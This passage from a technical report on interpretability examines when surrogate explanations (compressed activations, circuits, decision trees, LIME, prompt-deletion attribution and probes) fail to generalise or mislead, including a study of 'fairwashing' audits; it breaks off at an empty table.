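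The gap was larger for closing brackets and for repeated words, such as a variable's name, than for spaces and Java keywords. In the worst case, keeping only 16 of one head's 64 directions cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and 61% in other languages. That head appears to copy text from earlier in the function, which requires attending to exactly the right place. A much rougher simplification can still work when nearby text gives the answer.

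### Variance and importance

SVD keeps the directions in which activations vary most across the sample, but the network's computation may depend on a direction in which they vary little. Suppose a network's activations are two numbers, $(10a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1, and its output is $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, the first direction accounts for 99% of the variance but contains no information about the output.

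If $a$ and $b$ are equal throughout the fitting data, a single direction captures all the variance. A surrogate that keeps only this direction gives the right output on every held-out input from the same source, but it is always wrong on inputs where $a$ and $b$ differ, because it has effectively replaced $b$ with $a$.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found real networks that behave like the independent case. They trained small networks on 32 yes-or-no inputs to report an easy feature (whether one particular input is on) and a hard one (whether an odd number of four other inputs are on). The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Keeping only the two directions of greatest variance (the top two principal components)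 left accuracy perfect on the easy feature but reduced it to chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components.

The network used the low-variance direction. Pushing the activations along it flipped the network's answers about the hard feature and left the easy answers alone, unless the push was extremely large. Features present in 10% of the data also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, and unfamiliar inputs may well depend on features that were rare in the fitting data. The bias is not universal. In some tests, ResNets, a common type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Lampinen and colleagues suggest their result may explain the gaps in the bracket experiments, but they have not shown that it caused them.

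Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, checked the link between variance and importance in six language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The clearest case is GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. Two directions hold 90% of the variance in its final layer, but removing the variation along them does no harm. Keeping only the top 32 directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raises perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 29 to 269. Rare words are affected most. The median word in the rarest quarter needs more than 128 well-chosen directions, compared with eight in the most common quarter.

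In Pythia-70M and the final layers of the Qwen models, however, the high-variance directions were about as useful as directions chosen for their effect on the output, so variance is a poor guide to importance only in some models. Still, every model needed 70–90% of its directions to come within 5% of its normal perplexity, far more than anyone can read off a plot. *Representation biases* (2025) warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features with strong signals and neglect others that also matter.

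### Tests on larger models

The bracket networks were tiny, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They also chose which kinds of unfamiliar input to try, and the gap can disappear with a different choice, as the Java result shows. Studies from 2025 and 2026 on larger models mostly test other kinds of explanation, but several find the same weakness.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, study *circuits*. A circuit is a small part of a network that can still do a given task when the rest is disabled, so it serves as a surrogate for the whole network on that task. They score a circuit by how much of the full model's preference for the right answer it recovers, from 0 (no better than with everything disabled) to 1 (the same as the full model). They call this score faithfulness, which is fidelity in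 this report's terms.

One task was to read which object is in which box and then name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on held-out questions of that kind but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A comparison across three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, covered 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

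Fitting a surrogate on a wider range of inputs can improve its predictions without making its explanation more accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. One circuit fitted to an equal mix of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it would be wrong to read it as a single mechanism.

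Circuits that look different can still work the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that two groups of prompt templates for one grammar task produced circuits in GPT-2 small with almost no overlap, and concludes that the model uses different circuits for them. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying common or rare words, and found that the circuits looked different but worked broadly on each other's inputs. Low overlap by itself is therefore weak evidence that the workings differ. A better test is to run each circuit on every kind of input, as both Makou's and Rai's groups did.

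In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two bounds. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 on familiar prompts but 0.63 when the currency format changed.

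Their alternative is to intervene on the model to find the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result. They then copy that part from the new prompt into prompts that the model answers correctly, and check whether the answer changes to match. The method scored 0.91 on familiar prompts and 0.86 after the currency change, and it was the best predictor in eight of ten such shifts. Choosing directions by their effect on the output helped here, as expected if a surrogate loses what matters because it keeps whatever varies most.

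An explanation can sometimes hold on unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet using only text generalized to images, though it calls this observation very preliminary. But Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that unfamiliar text can rotate the directions a model uses away from those that such features cover.

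### What a useful out-of-distribution test set needs

To tell apart the explanations that still fit the data, a test needs inputs on which they predict different outputs. An unusual input won't necessarily do this. For example, $x$ and $|x|$ agree at a million just as they do at 1. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings that were either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could get all of these right by checking the nesting or just by counting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. Many networks followed one rule or the other, and a small group used only the first symbol.

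Checks that intervene on the network also need unfamiliar inputs, because a component that seems dispensable on familiar inputs may be essential on others. When Li and colleagues made every attention head spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the new strings changed a lot. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

Each group of test inputs should differ from the fitting data in one known way. Otherwise, a failure is hard to interpret. The new bracket patterns, for example, were also longer than the familiar ones, so either difference could explain a failure. The tester should choose these differences based on how people will use the model, before seeing the surrogate's results, and report each group separately.

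A surrogate must be judged by how well it matches the target model's answers, including the wrong ones. The one-hot surrogate looks like an improvement at greater depths when it is scored against the correct answers, and only a comparison with the original network shows that it is a worse guide to that network there. Huang and colleagues chose their test cases so that the model got half of them wrong.

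Unfamiliar inputs can no longer be used to test for missing coverage once the surrogate has been refitted on them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that adding deeper strings to the data used for clustering might narrow the gap. If it did, testing on strings of the same depth would then measure only sampling error, and a new test would need strings unfamiliar in some other way. Passing a test also shows only that the surrogate works on the kinds of input tried. The one-hot surrogate passed on new patterns, both short and long, but failed on deeper nesting, which a tester who tried only the new patterns would have missed.

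## When do trees and linear models fitted to a model's answers explain only their own sample?

The target model can label as many inputs as a tree or linear surrogate needs, but realistic inputs are harder to get. The builder can generate unlimited synthetic inputs, but the surrogate may then describe how the model treats cases that never occur. If the builder uses real inputs instead, the supply is limited, and the surrogate can overfit them like any other model.

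### Growing a tree from invented examples

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-building program, invents examples so that even its lowest questions rest on plenty of data:

1. It has the network label the network's own training examples, and records how often each feature takes each value.
2. It finds the leaf (an end point of the tree so far) where another question could add the most fidelity. This depends on how many inputs reach the leaf and on how often the tree and the network disagree about them.
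3. It tops up the examples at that leaf to at least 1,000 with invented inputs, which the network labels.
4. It picks the question that best separates the network's answers. The question can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
5. It stops splitting a leaf once the sample shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer. It stops altogether at 15 questions.

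In a test on recognising protein-coding DNA, the standard algorithm C4.5, trained on the original labels, built trees that averaged 155 questions and were 90.3% accurate, while TREPAN's averaged 10 questions and were 91.4% accurate.

TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, ignoring how features are related. For the bank's network, it might generate a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. The network classifies this applicant too, and the tree may use one of its 15 questions on such applicants. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples, so their scores already reflect any fidelity lost this way.

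Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, keep some of the links between features. They fit a distribution made of overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the real inputs. To split a leaf, they draw $n$ new inputs from the part of this distribution that leads there, label them with the target model, and choose the question that most reduces *Gini impurity*, the chance that two random inputs at the same leaf get different answers. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards the inputs that don't reach the leaf. After ten questions, a typical leaf receives about one input in a thousand, so the older method discards nearly all the inputs it draws.

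Across 12 further comparisons, the trees of Bastani and colleagues matched their targets better than those of CART, a standard algorithm that invents no data. Most of the gaps were small. One of the larger ones came from a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 patients, where fidelity to a random forest was 0.90 against 0.82. (The measure is $F_1$, a score out of 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.)

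They also prove that the method converges. Let $T^*$ be the tree that it would build with unlimited samples, and $\hat T$ the tree that it builds with $n$ samples per question. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, some $n$ is large enough that

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x \sim P}\big(\hat T(x) = T^*(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $P$ is the distribution of invented inputs. The same three researchers write in *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) that the tree therefore avoids overfitting, since the sampling error goes to zero. That is right about sampling error, but the tree converges to $T^*$ and not to the target $f$. A small tree may match $f$ badly however many samples go into it. And $P$ is itself a model fitted to real data. For their diabetes example, it came from the records of 404 patients with 384 features each, and no number of draws from $P$ will correct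 a mistake in $P$.

Convergence can also be slow. Bastani and colleagues built ten trees for the diabetes model and compared the questions at the same place in each, counting a match only if both the feature and the threshold were the same. Matches rose from 52% of questions with 2,000 samples per question to 67% with 20,000, compared with 25% for born-again trees. About a third of the questions still differed, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that a tree with a good enough fit "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model", because at most one of two different trees can mirror it exactly.

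### Fitting a line around one input

A small tree often can't match a complicated model everywhere. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the model only near one input. Suppose a classifier gives a 40-word email a 90% chance of being spam, and someone wants to know which words are responsible.

1. **Perturb.** LIME makes thousands of copies of the email, each with a random selection of words deleted.
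2. **Query.** The classifier gives a spam probability for every copy.
3. **Weight.** Copies closer to the original count for more. The weight of a copy $z$ is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original email $x$ and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. **Fit.** LIME selects a few words, say six, with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. It then chooses their coefficients to minimize the weighted squared error:

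$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. If "free" has a coefficient of 0.3, the surrogate's prediction falls by 30 percentage points when you remove that word.

LIME can overfit in practice if the weights are too concentrated, though in principle it need not, because more copies are always available. Suppose 50 of 5,000 copies have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.001. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum \pi)^2 / \sum \pi^2$, gives about 60. A builder who narrows $\sigma$ to make the explanation more local may be fitting 40 candidate words to the equivalent of 60 emails.

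Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the same copies used to fit it, which would hide any overfitting to those copies. An easy remedy is to estimate it on a second batch. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Reusing one sample

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) describes MAPLE, which trains a random forest using only a fixed set of real inputs, labeled with the target model's predictions. To explain an input $x$, MAPLE weights each of these examples based on how often the forest's trees put it in the same leaf as $x$, then fits a linear model to the weighted examples. Each explanation uses the same examples with different weights.

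Fitting the surrogate to real examples keeps it on inputs that matter, but the number of real examples near any given $x$ is limited. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020), Li, Nagarajan and colleagues asked how well such explanations hold for real inputs outside the sample. Testing the surrogate only at $x$ can't answer this, because a constant surrogate would pass, as Plumb and colleagues point out.

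The usual test builds an explanation at a real input and tries it on invented neighbours. Li and colleagues reverse the roles. They take a real input $x$, pick a nearby point $x'$, and see how well the explanation built for $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$. They call the average squared error *mirrored neighbourhood fidelity* (MNF), so despite the name, lower is better:

$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x} \Big[\big(f(x) - g_{x'}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

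$D$ is the distribution of real inputs, $N_x$ is a neighbourhood such as a bell curve centred on $x$, and $g_{x'}$ is the explanation built for $x'$. The reversal helps because every test input is real. Invented neighbours often fall where the model had no training data and behaves erratically, and a surrogate tested there scores better for fitting that erratic behaviour.

How far test error can exceed training error depends on how much the neighbourhoods overlap. For a sample of $m$ points, Li and colleagues measure this with a *disjointedness factor*:

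$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x')^2}\; dx'$$

where $p_i$ is the density of the neighbourhood around the $i$-th point. If all the neighbourhoods coincide, the square root is just $p(x')$ and the integral is 1. If none of them overlap, each contributes $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the total is $\sqrt{m}$. In a simple intermediate case, where every neighbourhood covers a share $q$ of the data, $\rho_S$ is $1/\sqrt{q}$. Neighbourhoods that cover 1% of the data each give a factor of 10.

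The bound then says that, with high probability,

$$\text{test MNF} \le \text{training MNF} + O\big(\rho_S \, \hat{\mathcal{R}}_S \ln m\big)$$

$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S$ measures how well the local models could fit pure noise on $m$ points, and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the gap is at most about $\rho_S/\sqrt{m}$, which in the simple case is $1/\sqrt{qm}$. Since $qm$ is the number of sample points in one neighbourhood, the bound implies that an explanation generalizes about as well as a small model fitted to that many points. With 10,000 points and 1% neighbourhoods, each explanation uses about 100 points and $1/\sqrt{qm}$ is 0.1. If the neighbourhoods shrink to 0.01% of the data, each explanation uses about one point, $1/\sqrt{qm}$ is 1, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

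Wider neighbourhoods therefore narrow the gap, but a straight line fits a wide region less well, so the training error rises. Li and colleagues saw both effects with neural networks trained on several standard regression datasets. They fitted explanations to half of the data held back from the networks and tested them on the other half. Test error exceeded training error, and on most datasets the gap narrowed as neighbourhoods widened. On every dataset, widening them over some range also reduced the test error, so choosing widths by training error alone would have made the neighbourhoods too small. With well-chosen widths, $\rho_S$ grew roughly as $m^{0.2}$, so a sample 100 times larger would raise it by a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 10 if the neighbourhoods were fully separate.

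These datasets had few features. When there are many, neighbourhoods hardly overlap, and Li and colleagues say that the bound becomes trivial for data such as images. If ten independent features are spread evenly over their ranges, a neighbourhood that spans a tenth of each range contains one input in ten billion. With 100 such features, a neighbourhood has to span more than 95% of every range to contain 1% of the data, so it is no longer local.

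The bound also covers only the average explanation, and it requires the builder to choose the neighbourhoods using separate data. MAPLE trains the forest that defines its neighbourhoods on the same examples it reweights, so the guarantee applies only if the builder splits the sample in two.

### Agreement nearby and agreement at the point

A local surrogate may describe the wrong region of the model even with unlimited fresh neighbours. For tabular data, LIME's software draws samples from across the whole dataset and relies on the weights to make the fit local. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) tested LIME on a random forest trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. LIME drew lines with similar slopes for three far-apart points, and each line followed the overall boundary between the crescents more than the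 nearby stretch. The lines agreed with the forest significantly less within a small circle around the point being explained than within a large one.

Narrowing the weights was not enough to fix this. Laugel and colleagues search outwards from the input for the nearest point where the model's predicted class changes, and sample around it. On credit data, their method raised the average local score from 0.67 to 0.85, while narrower weights raised it only to 0.70. On tennis data, narrower weights made the score slightly worse.

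Burger measured the same effect with a score that takes the difficulty of the region into account. *Target-Model Skill* compares the surrogate's squared error against $f$ with that of a stated reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{TMS} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse than the reference. If $r$ always returns the average of $f$ on the test inputs, the score equals $R^2$.

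Burger trained a small neural network on the crescents and picked 50 points where it was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each point, Burger fitted a logistic regression surrogate to 3,000 random neighbours and tested it on 4,500 new ones. Skill was measured against a constant, the network's average output on the fitting neighbours. Mean skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 within 0.3 of the point. At the points themselves, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average.

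This isn't overfitting, since the test neighbours were new. The whole-neighbourhood score looked good because only 4.3% of the neighbours fell within 0.3 of the point and 78% fell beyond 0.7, where the network is easier to match. Burger chose points on the decision boundary, where a network's output tends to change fastest, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. But close neighbours become much rarer with more features. If the same bell-shaped noise is added to ten features instead of two, about one neighbour in 700 million lands within 0.3 of the point, so a score averaged over that neighbourhood contains practically no information about the input being explained.

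There may be no single right distance either. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, fitted logistic regressions to a neural network within circles of different sizes around one point. As the circle grew, one feature's coefficient changed from negative to positive. So "this feature counts against you" and "this feature counts for you" can both accurately describe the same model, for regions of different sizes. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest showing users a range of sizes. At the least, an explanation should include the size of the region it describes.

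### Applicants with negative income

Burger also checked whether the invented neighbours could exist, with data from Adult, a US census dataset often used to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Burger made ten random splits, picked 25 people from each, and generated 5,000 neighbours for each of these 250 from five numerical features. Adding independent bell-shaped noise to each feature produced an impossible record 72.9% of the time, usually because of a negative capital gain or capital loss. For someone with zero for both, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of copies. Noise that preserved the correlations between features produced impossible records 73.2% of the time, and resampling real records from nearby produced none.

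In a separate test on six features, LIME's own sampler did far better by this standard, with only 0.2% of its records impossible. However, a detector for unusual combinations flagged 36% of the sampler's records, compared with 10% of real records it had not seen, so a record can have every value within its limits and still be an implausible combination.

Burger then tested how much the choice of neighbours affects the explanation. Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest for another 250 people from ten splits of the same dataset, using six sampling methods, and scored the surrogates on 50 nearby real records per person. Five of the methods resampled real neighbours, some after shuffling the features among them. These five had almost the same fidelity, with mean squared errors between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet shuffling changed which feature ranked as most important for 16% to 20% of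 the people, while drawing a new sample by the same method changed it for 8%.

LIME's own sampler gave a different top feature from plain resampling for 90% of the people, and its error was nearly three times as high, at 0.017. It differs from the other methods in several ways, and the experiment does not show which of them is responsible. The 8% is more troubling in a way, because a user could not tell from the fidelity scores that the top feature depended on which sample was drawn.

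### Deleting parts of a prompt

The same method works on language models if the components are passages of a prompt. *ContextCite* (2024) uses it to find which parts of a supplied text led a model to write a particular sentence. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), ContextCite splits the text into sources, repeatedly deletes a random selection of them, and runs the model once on each shortened prompt to find the probability of the original response. A Lasso regression then predicts the change in that probability, on a log-odds scale, from the list of deleted sources, and each source's coefficient is its attribution.

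Samples are unlimited in principle, but every deletion requires a full run of the language model, so compute limits their number in practice. Suppose a text has 100 sources and there is enough compute for 32 deletions. Ordinary regression has 101 adjustable numbers and can match all 32 observations exactly in infinitely many ways. Lasso makes the problem manageable by assuming that only a few sources matter. *ContextCite* tests this assumption with responses by Llama-3-8B to 1,000 examples from a set of news articles and 1,000 from a set of factual questions. It counts a source as relevant to a sentence if deleting that source alone at least doubles or halves the sentence's probability, and measures the surrogate's error for different numbers of deletions. It concludes that a small number of deletions is enough because few sources are relevant. A response that draws on most of a long document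 would need more deletions.

New random deletions are a good held-out test for this kind of overfitting, but they don't test whether the surrogate is accurate near the user's original prompt. If each of 100 sources has a 50% chance of deletion, nearly every test prompt keeps between 35 and 65 of them, while the original prompt has all 100.

This matters most when sources repeat each other. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the model gives its answer if at least one is present. The output is scored 1 with the answer and 0 without it. If each passage is deleted independently with probability 0.5, the best linear surrogate gives each a coefficient of 0.5 and has an $R^2$ of 0.67. It predicts that deleting one passage from the full prompt will lower the output by 0.5, but the output will not change. Deleting one source at a time understates the passages' importance instead, giving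 both a score of zero although the answer depends on having one of them. A surrogate with a term for the pair would get every case right, but 100 sources form 4,950 pairs, and each extra term makes it easier to overfit a small number of deletions.

Running the deletions on a smaller language model saves money, but *AttriBoT* reports that the resulting attributions match those from the original model less closely.

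### Equally good surrogates that disagree

A surrogate's explanation can be false even when the surrogate is not overfit, its test inputs are realistic and its fidelity is high in the right region. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with two features that are always equal. The model uses one and the surrogate uses the other, so they agree on every input that can occur.

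Real features are rarely identical, but they don't need to be. Lakkaraju and Bastani worked with records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They surveyed 47 law students about what a risk model should consider. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and all wanted it to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, and three rule-based surrogates for it. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of the surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

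| Shown to the students | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Held-out fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with only the approved features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large for small groups to explain. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The fidelity scores did not help them, because the most misleading surrogate scored higher than one that 70% trusted and almost as high as the one that revealed race and gender.

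A company could exploit this deliberately. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a firm that answers complaints about an unfair model by publishing a fairer surrogate as its explanation. Their program, LaundryML, searches for lists of if-then rules that score well on a combination of agreement with the model, fairness and brevity. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' shares of favourable verdicts. On the Adult data, a random forest had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list with a gap of 0.058 that agreed with the forest on 90.8% of the people in the complaining group. On criminal records from Florida, it cut a racial gap from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement with the model was only 74.8%, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

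Making explanations look fair was even easier for individuals, because the surrogate had to match only one decision. The forest rejected 2,634 women in the Adult test whose neighbourhoods showed a clear gap between men and women. For each of them, LaundryML found rules that gave the same decision while treating the men and women around her equally.

A surrogate with 91% fidelity can still hide a gap of 13 percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable verdicts. If the groups are the same size and the surrogate disagrees with the model on a share $d$ of people, all of those disagreements can fall in one group and change its rate by $2d$. Disagreement on 9.2% of people can therefore move the gap by up to 18 points. Disagreement would have to be below 6.5% to ensure that the surrogate could not hide the entire 13-point gap, and lower still if one group is smaller.

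The 2019 experiments suggested that fairwashing might be detectable, because the laundered rules matched the forest slightly less well on people outside the complaining group. If fairwashing is a kind of overfitting, held-out data should expose it. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested that idea in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using four datasets, four types of target model and three types of surrogate. Logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the target model had a fidelity above 81% on the hardest dataset and above 90% on the other three. Their fidelity was comparable on a new group of people and on the group they were built for, and they also matched other models trained for the same task. The researchers conclude that a change in fidelity is not a workable way to detect fairwashing.

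An auditor with access to the model can avoid relying on correlated features by changing only the race in a real defendant's record and sending it to the model again. If the answer changes, the model uses race, whatever the surrogate's rules suggest. The altered record may be unlikely, which is a drawback when explaining ordinary cases but useful here, because the model and its surrogate can be told apart only on such records.

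The 2021 study also proposes computing the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates, instead of accepting whichever one the company offers. If the range runs from fair to unfair, a surrogate's fidelity can't show whether the model is fair. At least for this measure of fairness, an auditor who can see the model's verdicts can then simply count the favourable ones in each group, without using a surrogate.

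## How can one tell whether a probe reads the model or has learned the task itself?

Decision trees and LIME explanations imitate a model's outputs. A probe is instead a surrogate for the best possible guess, based on the model's activations, about some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Its score measures how accurately it predicts the labels for that property, not how often it agrees with the model's outputs.

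A probe trained to identify nouns can score highly for two reasons. The activations may mark nouns clearly, so the probe only has to read that signal. Or the activations may encode something else, such as the identity of the word, and the probe has learned from its training examples which words are nouns. In the second case, the finding "this layer represents parts of speech" mostly describes the probe.

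### Fitting 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. To fit 500 labelled examples perfectly, it is enough to solve 500 equations of the form

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations for example $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". With more unknowns than equations, there are infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels are. Coin flips will do. The same holds for up to $d+1$ examples in $d$ dimensions, as long as the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line.

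Beyond $d+1$ examples, some labellings become impossible, but very few at first. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, the share of all labellings of $n$ points that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

This share is also the chance of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ coin flips. For $d = 4{,}096$, it is exactly half at 8,194 examples. It falls sharply, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to 1% at 8,400.

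Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training examples is no evidence that the activations hold the property. Researchers still occasionally report training scores. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) compared another tool with a probe scored on its own training data, and warned that the result might reflect memorisation. Testing on held-out examples exposes memorisation, because a probe fitted to coin flips will predict only about half of the new flips correctly.

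### Random labels that pass a held-out test

Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe can also memorise in a way that carries over to new sentences. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. They also set a *control task*, in which each distinct word gets one random tag wherever it appears, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and applying the tag memorised for it. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

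| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All these accuracies come from sentences outside the training set. A probe can still score 93% on random tags because the words in those sentences mostly appear in the training set too. If 95% of them do, a perfect lookup table gets those tags right and guesses a few of the rest. The auditor's test in the discussion of held-out sets had the same flaw, because its new rows reused old templates. Holding out whole words instead of sentences would reduce accuracy on the random tags to chance.

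Comparing training and test accuracy does not help here, because a probe that acts as a lookup table does well on both. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but neither it nor stopping the training early made them consistently more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also worked, but the right amount was hard to find.

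On a harder task, the hidden layer made the probe's grammar score impossible to interpret. The probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, and the control task randomly assigned each word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last. With a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the probe scored 92.3% on grammar and 93.0% on the random rules.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

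### Is learning the task a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between reading the representation and learning the task as a "false dichotomy". They take the purpose of probing to be estimating *mutual information*, or how much knowing the activations $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

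$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains for an ideal guesser who sees the activations. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's own remaining uncertainty, its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never smaller. So

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

If a yes-or-no property has one bit of uncertainty and a linear probe reduces it to 0.4 bits, the activations hold at least 0.6 bits of information about the property. If a larger probe reduces it to 0.25 bits, they hold at least 0.75 bits. Both bounds are true, but the second is more informative, so on this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

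This argument holds only if the cross-entropy is measured on new data. A probe that has memorised coin flips has near-zero cross-entropy on its training data, so the formula would imply that the activations contain nearly a full bit of information about each flip.

Pimentel and colleagues also point out a problem with measuring total information. Two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so in principle one can always recover the sentence from the activations. The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and so would an encrypted copy of the sentence. This means total information cannot distinguish a layer that has computed the grammar from one that only carries the words forward. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing may not be well grounded and that the field needs a definition of *ease of extraction*.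 Restricting the probe is a crude attempt at one. If a linear probe can extract a property, the model's next layer probably could too, but this is less clear for a property that takes 1,000 hidden units and 40,000 sentences to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues still use a baseline. They compare a probe on the activations of BERT, another early language model, with a probe given only the word's identity. For parts of speech, BERT's activations were more informative than the word alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, they were more informative in every language, but by 12% at most. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a lookup table does well even on the real tags. Hewitt and Liang's worry about lookup therefore applies fully to parts of speech, which makes them a poor test of what a model derives from context.

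### Probing a network that has learned nothing

A control task is supposed to measure the probe alone, since no model would represent random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control on GPT-2 small and on a copy with its parameters reset to random values. If accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same on both. A probe with a hidden layer scored 69.6% on random tags with the trained network's activations and 45.7% with the untrained one's. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the representation, presumably because training makes each word easier to identify.

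This undermines selectivity as a way to rank probes more than as a warning about a particular result. Judging a probe's score of 97% on some layer requires knowing how well that probe could have done by lookup on that layer, which the control task measures.

The untrained copy is a useful baseline in its own right. Li and colleagues also ran the real tasks on it, with the following results for the probe with a hidden layer:

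| Task | Trained GPT-2 (%) | Untrained GPT-2 (%) | Always the commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
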